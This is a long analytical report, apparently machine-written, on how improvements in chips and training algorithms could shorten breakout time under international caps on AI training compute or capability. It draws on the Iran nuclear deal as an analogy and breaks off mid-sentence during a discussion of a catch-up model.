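# How Progress in Chips and Algorithms Can Undermine Long-Lived Caps on AI Capability

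## What is a capability cap, and what can grow beneath it?

A capability cap is an agreed upper limit on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become. States could write one into a treaty, or companies could adopt one among themselves. Those who propose caps mostly want time, either to learn how to make very capable systems safe or to prepare society for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to last for decades if necessary. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to pause work on the most advanced systems temporarily under a proposal named Plan A.

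A cap limits the capability of the AI systems that the parties build, but the capability they could reach if they stopped complying can keep rising for as long as the agreement lasts.

Two rival states could agree never to use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to measure the size of a training run) to train an AI system, and both could keep their word for ten years. During those years, their companies would go on buying chips to run the permitted systems, and their researchers would go on finding better training methods. Suppose each state ends up with ten times as many chips, and the new methods need a tenth of the computation for the same result. Chip stocks and training efficiency would then each have doubled roughly every three years, which is slow by the standards of the 2020s. A forbidden system that would have tied up every chip in one of the states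 for five years on the day of signing would take eighteen days in year ten, even though both states had complied and inspectors had found no violation. That figure covers only computing time, and failed runs and engineering work would add to it.

### Three ways to write the limit

The effect of this growth on an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. A compute cap limits inputs, either the FLOP used to train one system or the number of chips one party may hold. A cap on tested capability forbids any system that reaches a set level of performance, such as human level across most intellectual work. A freeze sets the limit at the level of the best current systems. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, lists these options and notes that a freeze could either hold each company at its own present level or let the laggards catch up with the leader. Inspectors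 still need a way to measure compliance with a freeze. If they count FLOP, it will behave like a compute cap, and if they use tests, it will behave like a cap on tested capability.

Most people, including MIRI's team, would rather limit capability itself. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its draft treaty uses FLOP thresholds instead because developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. Developers can estimate FLOP before training begins, and inspectors can verify them by monitoring chips. But FLOP track capability only roughly, because a system with better data and algorithms can beat one that took more computation to train.

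MIRI also distinguishes two possible aims for the limit. It could be set low enough that nobody ever surpasses the systems that existed before the agreement, which might appeal to someone worried about jobs. Or it could be meant only to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. MIRI wants the latter, but nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take, so it sets the limit well below the present frontier as a precaution. Existing systems would stay in use, including those that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

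### Effective compute

To compare the kinds of cap it helps to put chips and methods on one scale. Effective compute does this by multiplication:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 on a reference date, here the day of signing. If researchers later find methods that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, efficiency rises to 10, and a run of 10²⁴ physical FLOP counts as 10²⁵ effective FLOP. Such gains are called algorithmic progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the same definition in a report on how quickly AI might automate most mental work. In its example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

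Using a single multiplier for the gain from a new method is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of the size of the run. Where the old method needs computation C, the new one needs C divided by f(C), and f may be quite different at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10²⁸. If f rises with scale, experiments on small runs allowed by the cap will understate how much the same method would help a party that broke the cap and trained with all the compute it had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that scale and methods complement each other, so growth in only one of them is a poor guide to performance over many orders of magnitude. Under a compute cap, lawful developers improve their methods while the size of their runs stays fixed, so a nominal tenfold gain from better methods may be worth less than tenfold in practice.

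With those reservations, we can work through the scenario of the two states. Suppose that on the day of signing, each state owned enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Suppose also that the alternative cap, on tested capability, is set at the level a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produced that day. All figures are in effective FLOP.

| | Day of signing | Year ten, compute cap | Year ten, cap on tested capability |
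|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run within the cap | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Largest run the chips and methods could support | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Ratio between them | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Under the compute cap, the permitted level of capability has risen, so both states may lawfully train systems that would have broken the spirit of the agreement ten years earlier. Finke (2026) states in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on training compute does not pause AI, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. In time, developers may be able to train a dangerous system without exceeding the cap.

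Under the cap on tested capability, the permitted level stays the same. The only change for lawful systems is that they need less computation, with 10²³ physical FLOP now enough to reach the limit. All of the growth is in what a party could do by breaking the agreement. Researchers measure algorithmic progress both as the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of computation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both.

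The ratio in the last row of the table is ten times smaller under the compute cap because the permitted level has risen towards the forbidden one, while the largest possible run is the same in both columns. The smaller ratio therefore doesn't indicate safety. A party that breaks a compute cap also starts from a stronger lawful system, which matters if AI helps to build AI. *AI breakout time* argues that the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capability will take less time than the step from 60% to 80%, because the better system does more of the research.

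Better methods also make inspection harder, which the table does not show. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that as dangerous systems need less computation, developers can train them on small clusters of chips that no inspector watches. In its limiting case, a single consumer graphics card is enough, and governing AI through its hardware would probably stop working. A cap on tested capability has the same weakness wherever inspectors rely on large data centres to know where to look.

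### Chips, lawful methods and forbidden methods

Chips and published methods can both accumulate while everyone complies with a cap, but they call for different treatment. Chips are physical objects with a traceable supply chain, so inspectors can count them and a treaty could in principle limit their number. Published methods that anyone may lawfully use add to what a party could do if it broke the cap and, under a compute cap, to what it may do while complying.

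The most unusual of the three is the stock of methods that people know but the agreement forbids them to use, because these methods improve only systems that break the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* finds such a stock in the AI Futures Project's proposal, under which companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A party that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once, without having to discover or steal anything. A government can dismantle a data centre, but it has no comparable way to make people forget a published idea.

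MIRI's draft treaty would create a smaller stock of the same sort. Inspectors would allow monitored training runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. If that rule held, the largest lawful run in the table's compute-cap column would stay at 10²⁴ effective FLOP, and the compute cap would behave much like a cap on tested capability. Methods found later would matter only if someone broke the agreement. The draft therefore restricts research into new methods as well as their use, and MIRI admits it is gambling that any illicit research that evades the restrictions will not be enough.

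*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations developers could still have made under various limits on FLOP. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### From overhang to response window

The overhang is the gap between the capability that existing chips and known methods could produce and the capability the cap allows. In the table it is the ratio in the last row. The word has several meanings in debates about AI. This one is close to the meaning in *Cruxes for overhang* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, where there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were free to do so. AI Impacts measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute, but also gives a reason to discount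 the measure somewhat, which is that developers learn from each step. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before than for a team that jumped straight from 10²⁴.

Defection is a party's breach of the cap, whether secret or open. Breakout time runs from the start of the breach until the defector has a capability that the other parties can no longer counter. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time* borrows the idea but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Having twenty-five pounds of enriched uranium does not speed up enriching the next twenty-five, whereas AI systems and AI chips both help produce better AI.

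Where breakout time ends is a matter of judgment, and writers differ. *AI breakout time* ends it when AI can improve itself with no human help or carry out an attack with biological weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between a leading and a following country, ends it when the follower draws level with the leader's frozen systems. That is a much lower bar, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

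After detecting a breach, the other parties need time to agree on what they saw and respond, perhaps by restarting their own programmes. The response window is breakout time minus the time needed to respond. If breakout takes twelve months and a response takes four, the others have eight months to discover the breach. If breakout time halves to six months, the window shrinks by three quarters, to two months.

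In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months while both countries' AI capabilities stay fixed. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader, while one that cheats after two years of compliance needs 5.74 months to cover the same distance. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.

No court can make great powers honour a treaty, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to comply given what the others would do, including how they would react to a breach. Critics of AI agreements argue that the temptation to defect would be too strong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds that verification weakens this temptation, because a defector has little chance to build a large lead if the others can spot a breach and resume their own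 programmes at once. This argument depends on the response window staying open. Finke considers a bleaker case, in which the signatories cannot switch off each other's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Nothing in that case makes the reputational damage from cheating increase as chips improve.

AI Impacts observes that overhang is harmless under a stable limit that nobody can evade, since what developers would do without the limit then makes no difference. This is true, but it assumes stability. If overhang shortens the response window, and a shorter window makes cheating more attractive, then stability depends on how much overhang has built up beneath the limit. This report tests the thesis that a cap that is stable when signed can become unstable even if nobody breaks it. Whether this happens depends on inspection as well as on growth in chips and methods, and inspectors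 may improve too. AI Impacts expects a given limit on training runs to become harder to monitor as the world's total compute rises, but leaves open whether better monitoring will make up for it.

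## How fast would algorithms and chips improve once a cap is in force?

In the example of the two states, chip stocks and training efficiency each grew about 1.26x a year, well below the rates of the 2020s. But the 2020s rates come from a period without a cap, when developers could train ever larger systems, and a cap might slow both kinds of growth.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

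Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the training computation, capability and release date of released systems. They estimate how much of the improvement over time came from extra computation and attribute the rest to better methods, though that remainder also includes gains from better training data.

The classic estimate that algorithms improve about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The study is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so it misses the later training that teaches current systems to reason step by step. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this assumption might make the growth rate as much as nine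 times slower, as Anson Ho, one of the study's researchers, concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also worked on, estimates that methods improve about 6x a year. It first combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Models within a generation share a training recipe but were trained with different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows how much extra compute raises capability. The first two generations imply that methods improved 5x and 4x a year, while the third implies 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

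MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. It takes one capability level at a time, finds models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16x a year. The post forecasts a 20x fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x, so the 60x in the title is well above its central estimate.

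Catching up should be quicker than leading, because followers can copy what the leader did and can train a small model on the output of a large one, which developers call distillation. Epoch AI mentions an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. But a trend estimated from a few models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, a rate of improvement that would exceed 200 million times if it continued for a year.

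Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithms improve 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the pre-training estimates he collected run from about 1.1x to 300x, including error bars. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with lower figures of roughly 3x to 4x, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13x a year, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

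### How fast chips accumulate

Estimates for chips vary less. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses 1.3x a year for growth in performance per dollar. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), compares the rental prices of two chips and finds that a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019, or growth of 1.6x a year. However, his speed for the newer chip, Nvidia's H100, is about twice Barnett's. With Barnett's speed, the growth would be 1.4x a year.

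The world's total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than the quality of each chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that this capacity grows about 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. If performance per dollar accounts for 1.3x of that, the remaining 2.5x comes from buyers spending more.

Spending is the part of chip growth that a cap is most likely to affect. Developers buy their chips largely with investors' money, and some of those investors are presumably betting on much stronger systems that a cap would forbid. But permitted systems need chips too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the current build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If spending held steady while performance per dollar kept growing at 1.3x a year, the chips bought each year would deliver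 about fourteen times as much computation after a decade. If the total stock of computing power kept growing at 3.3x a year, it would be nearly 400 times larger after five years. The example of the two states is therefore close to the pessimistic case for chip growth.

### When would a capped run catch up?

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. A lawful run could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP made with the methods known on the day of signing once methods became 500 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by the same factor every year, the number of years this takes is the logarithm of 500 divided by the logarithm of that factor.

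| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 5.7 |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 2.7 |
| 16x | MIRI, median line | 2.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, figure in the title | 1.5 |

More or faster chips don't change these numbers, because the limit is on FLOP. The calculation assumes that the yearly gain stays constant and that developers may lawfully use the new methods. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as in one 500 times larger, and that systems with equal test scores are equally capable. Developers can tune a model to the tests, so the last assumption probably makes catching up look somewhat faster than it is.

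The catch-up rates in the bottom two rows also apply only if somebody has already trained the larger system. If the treaty came into force before anyone had, there would be nothing to copy or distil. Even if the larger system existed, the rates would apply only until the lawful system matched it.

A cap that stopped training runs from growing would cut AI progress by nearly half, even if methods kept improving at their old pace. On the capability scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best systems have improved by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have given about 0.3. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above the original GPT-4. With compute fixed, developers would need about three and a half years to make a gain of that size, or two to ten years given the paper's range of uncertainty.

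### Could researchers still make discoveries?

A plain cap does not ban research into new methods, but it may deprive researchers of the compute they need for experiments. Barnett tried to find out how much that would matter. From the published accounts of five open models, the latest being Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, he listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP spent on all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

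Some of the innovations took very little compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Several of these nine were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check that they worked without training a whole model, although testing them could still take a lot of hardware.

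Barnett then imagined two caps. One would have limited the compute for developing an innovation to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP. The other would have limited researchers to hardware no faster than eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

Both are much tighter than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, which lets a developer do as many runs as its chips allow. But experiments are getting bigger. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that the typical innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap at that level would allow nearly all research today but might hinder half of new research a few years later.

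The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, so it understates how much compute innovation takes. Barnett also points out a bias in the other direction, since researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to be frugal with it. The more serious weakness for our purposes is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally, so it doesn't show whether losing half of them would remove almost none of the progress or almost all of it.

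### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to work out which innovations mattered most between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x each. Together with the switch to the Transformer, they reduced it by 7.9x, well below the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other papers' estimates for untested innovations still left the total below 100x, compared with the 22,000x in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

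Scale explains much of the gap. When the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x as the models improved. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute puts an early Transformer's advantage over an LSTM at 352x. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes a further factor of 3.7. The full reconstruction reaches 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

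If this is right, what looked like a steady stream of inventions was largely the growing payoff from a couple of them as training runs got larger. In the paper's example, a series of ever larger modern Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no progress when measured against a plainer Transformer of the same size. A compute cap would stop developers from using ever more FLOP, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth.

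Researchers under a cap could have found one of the two big changes but might have missed the other. The Transformer would have fitted easily under both of Barnett's imaginary caps, so a small experiment can uncover an idea whose main benefit comes later. Before the better rule for dividing compute was found, developers followed a worse one that came partly from experiments on models that were too small. The two rules give similar results until training runs become large, so researchers who could never train a large model might have gone on using the worse one.

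There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 88%. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for methods whose advantage grows with scale and judged the effect negligible. The experiments deserve more weight on that point, because historical models got bigger and better at the same time, which makes the causes hard to separate afterwards. Epoch AI raises a more difficult problem for the scale explanation, which is that AI capabilities improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

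We would most like to know how fast methods improve when the size of the training run stays the same. One rough estimate comes from Ho, who compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of training compute, and finds a gain of 2x to 5x a year. GPT-3 would have been legal under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so this comparison is close to the situation of a capped developer.

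The other answer comes from a contest that Gundlach analysed, in which programmers compete to train a small GPT-2-like model to a set standard as fast as possible. They all use eight H100s, the hardware allowed by Barnett's second cap. Gundlach combines the contest results with earlier GPT-2 records and finds a gain of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026 with the training data held constant, and about 2.2x with better data included. Even these figures may overstate progress under a cap, because contestants could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more compute, and some of their tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. The lawful run in the table would need thirteen years to catch up at 1.6x a year, and a little under four at 5x. The range from 1.6x to 5x seems a better guide to progress under a compute cap than the top rates in the table, which depend heavily on larger runs or on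 copying a leader.

### What happens if compute for research stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and argue that algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. They use the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and new methods come from experiments:

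growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ describes how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the time horizon's growth rate.

The model was built to study a commercial slowdown. It uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. It projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extrapolated. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

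The evidence for this model is thin, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They checked one of its predictions on two families of AI models and got a good fit, but other theories make the same prediction. They also assume that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that progress on its own scale almost doubled in speed around April 2024. Finally, the model treats compute as the only limit on research, which rules out by assumption any acceleration from AI researchers.

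The model is useful for a treaty mainly because it distinguishes training from experiments. A limit on the size of each run stops the growth of training compute but allows the total used for experiments to keep growing. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 already went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A limit on the total stock of chips would also constrain experiments, since they would have to share a fixed supply.

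Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both been growing about 3x a year, so that efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far. With growth that fast, the whole history of the field amounts to about eleven months of work at the current pace. If research effort then stopped growing, making methods 500 times as efficient would take some 450 years, compared with 5.7 in the table. If efficiency had instead been growing 10x a year, with the same growth in research effort, it would take 17 years, compared with 2.7. The 450-year figure is not a literal forecast, but both calculations show that algorithmic progress has relied on rapidly growing research effort, and that a cap that froze this effort would slow progress much more than one that only limited the size of runs.

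### Does scarcity make researchers more inventive?

Methods may pay off at large scale because that is where developers wanted them to work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company that expects to have ten times the compute next year has little reason to perfect small training runs. If a cap allowed only small runs, the same talent and money would go into improving them, as already happens to some extent in university laboratories. Barnett expects researchers to respond to scarce compute by running smaller experiments and dropping unpromising ones earlier.

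This is plausible, and no historical study can rule it out, because leading developers have never faced a lasting limit on compute. The contest on eight H100s is some evidence against a large effect. Its entrants have a strong incentive to make a small run efficient, but their rate of 1.6x a year is slower than any in the table. Gundlach does say, however, that progress has recently sped up. Ho also doubts that many large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since developers would probably have found them by now.

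DeepSeek is an ambiguous example of whether a shortage of chips speeds up algorithmic progress. It came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months and with less training compute, and the shortage may have pushed it to find more efficient methods. But Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped a great deal, and distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. Under a cap, developers could distil the systems that existed before it, but would then have no stronger ones to use.

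If researchers shifted their effort to methods designed for small training runs, those methods would make lawful systems more capable, but might do less for a party that later broke the cap and trained a very large system. In the extreme, researchers under a cap would have no reason to look for large-scale methods and no way to test them.

### AI systems as researchers

All these rates come from a time when people did most of the research. Permitted AI systems are already taking over some of it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

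Better AI could find better methods, which produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could accelerate progress without growth in human researchers or training compute. Their result is relevant to a compute cap, which also holds training compute fixed. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's capability index and calculate that, for progress to accelerate, each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its model Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% for each of the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high.

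The 15% threshold assumes that methods improve 3x a year. If they improve 6x a year for the same research effort, the threshold falls to about 9%, and at 10x it falls to about 7%, which is below the reported gain. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold, so we can't say with any confidence whether the field is above or below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to rise as AI improves.

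More direct evidence comes from tests in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of the same sort of small model as in the contest on eight H100s. The agents found easy improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than that of human programmers. This suggests that AI could give research under a cap a burst of easy gains without sustaining a faster rate of progress. The agents will improve, however, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "not yet".

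Under a compute cap, better algorithms can still make permitted AI systems better at research, which can lead to further improvements in algorithms. A cap on tested capability would break this feedback loop by limiting how capable each system can be, but it would not limit how many copies of a permitted system can work on research at once. If the chip stock grew 3.3x a year, the number of copies could grow at least as fast, and faster if each copy came to need less compute. The extra copies would add more to algorithmic progress if research is short of workers. If it is instead short of compute for experiments, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, they would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

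## Why does breakout time get shorter as years pass?

Progress in chips and algorithms threatens a cap mainly by shortening the time a defector needs to exceed it. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment.

### The Iran deal's one-year margin

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235. Power-reactor fuel is usually enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) defines breakout as producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on how fast a country's centrifuges can enrich uranium and how much partly enriched uranium it already has. The Iran nuclear deal limited both, allowing Iran to run up to 5,060 centrifuges and keep up to 300 kilograms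 of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to no more than 3.67%.

US intelligence put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The deal's limits would raise it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Barack Obama, later explained that a year was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response.

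The limits on centrifuges and stockpiles would begin to expire in January 2026, and breakout time would then fall again. Obama acknowledged in an April 2015 interview with the broadcaster NPR that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015). The State Department claimed the same day that he had meant a future without a deal, as The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment* (2015) reported. That claim seems inconsistent with the transcript, where he goes on to argue that the deal would still be worth having because it would provide a year's warning for more than a decade, the United States would learn far more about Iran's programme, and a future president could still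 act.

In July 2016, the Associated Press obtained Iran's long-term enrichment plan. CBS News reported that, from January 2027, the plan allowed Iran to replace its centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 machines that were up to five times as efficient. Iran could then enrich more than twice as fast, which the Associated Press calculated would cut breakout time to six months or less. The State Department replied that the decline would be gradual because the limit on the stockpile would stay in force until year 15. After seeing the plan, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated a breakout time of four months at year 13, down from its previous estimate of six.

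None of these forecasts depended on Iran cheating. Nobody found out which was right, because President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. From July 2019, inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) judged that Iran had carefully calibrated these breaches to gain leverage. By March 2022, the US government estimated that breakout time was as little as one week.

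Returning to the deal would have lengthened breakout time but not restored the full year, State Department officials said, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and inspectors left. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026 that inspectors still couldn't verify where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium was.

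The fall in breakout time from a year to a week is poor evidence for what happens to an agreement that everyone obeys, because most of it came from open breaches after one side had left. The earlier forecasts, which all showed a decline but at different speeds, are better evidence, and so is the lasting effect of what Iran's engineers had learned.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Negotiators knew roughly how much uranium Iran would need for a bomb, and that amount would not change over time. Nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce an AI system that other countries could not counter, and the amount falls as methods improve. Iran's breakout time would also have shortened on a schedule that the negotiators set, as limits expired on agreed dates. Under a cap on AI, breakout time will shorten even if no limit expires, unless the parties also restrict chips and research.

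An AI cap would also differ from the Iran deal in whom it limits. Iran accepted special limits under a deal with countries that mostly had nuclear weapons already and could respond to a breach with sanctions or force. A cap between two AI powers would limit both, and each might respond to a breach by restarting its own programme. The growth in chips that helps a defector would also speed up this response, but it would do little to help governments agree sooner on what they have seen.

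### The time needed for one training run

The simplest estimate of how breakout time changes covers only the final training run:

training time = effective compute required / (chip speed × algorithmic efficiency)

Chip speed here means the total useful FLOP per second of the defector's chips. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but large training runs keep chips busy only part of the time. At 40% of their peak, 100,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and take about 145 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they will be nine times as efficient after two years, so the same chips will need only about 16 days to reach the same capability.

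The previous section concluded that gains of 1.6x to 5x a year were a better guide to progress under a compute cap. The table shows how long the run would take after two years of progress at different rates, first with the same chips and then with a chip stock that grows 3.3x a year, the recent worldwide rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Same 100,000 chips | Chip stock growing 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
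| None | 145 days | 13 days |
| 1.6x | 57 days | 5 days |
| 3x | 16 days | 1.5 days |
| 5x | 6 days | 0.5 days |

These figures assume that the new methods work as well in the forbidden run as in the small runs where researchers tested them. They also leave out most of what a defector would have to do. It would need to bring its chips together, gather data and run experiments to learn how to train a system much larger than any it had built before. Some attempts would fail. Even with a working system, it would need time to turn it into an advantage over its rivals.

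Such steps limit how far breakout time can fall. Suppose they take six months however good the chips and algorithms are, and that the chip stock stays the same while algorithms improve 3x a year. Breakout time would be about 325 days on the day of signing, 196 after two years and 182 after four. Nearly all of the reduction comes early, while training is still a large part of the total.

Iran's programme had slow steps of this kind too. In 2015 US intelligence thought Iran would need a year to design and build the rest of a weapon, which it could do while enriching the uranium. By 2022 enrichment would have taken only a week, but a State Department official still put the other work at about a year. The widely quoted one-week figure was right for the uranium but made a finished bomb sound much closer than it was. The Congressional Research Service also notes that breakout estimates assumed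 Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

But the six months in the AI example would probably not stay fixed. More chips allow more experiments, so they speed up the research as well as the final run. We need a model of the research to estimate how much they speed it up.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI systems when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Their compute continues to double every six months. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

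If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways. Each month, its own research adds a certain amount of capability, and diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up because there is less left to copy.

To see how these combine, suppose first that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed *a*. Call the gap at the start of the breach G₀, and the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month δ. The time to draw level is then

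T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the breach begins. If that research is weak, u is large and catching up takes a long time, since the follower must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. Raising *a* lowers u and shortens the catch-up.

Gan wants a six-month lead to take twelve months to close. In the constant-speed version, this requires u to be about 3.9 and diffusion to close about 13% of the gap each month. The follower would catch up in six months if it kept its initial speed, but it closes only about 69% of the gap in that time. Closing the other 31% takes another six months.

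If both countries comply for a year before the follower cheats, the gap and the share of it that diffusion closes each month stay the same. But the follower has four times as much compute, so *a* has doubled and *u* has halved. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months. After two years of compliance, *a* has quadrupled and the catch-up time is 5.1 months.

Gan's full model also lets the follower's research speed up during the breach, as its chips accumulate and its AI systems become better at research. The results are similar:

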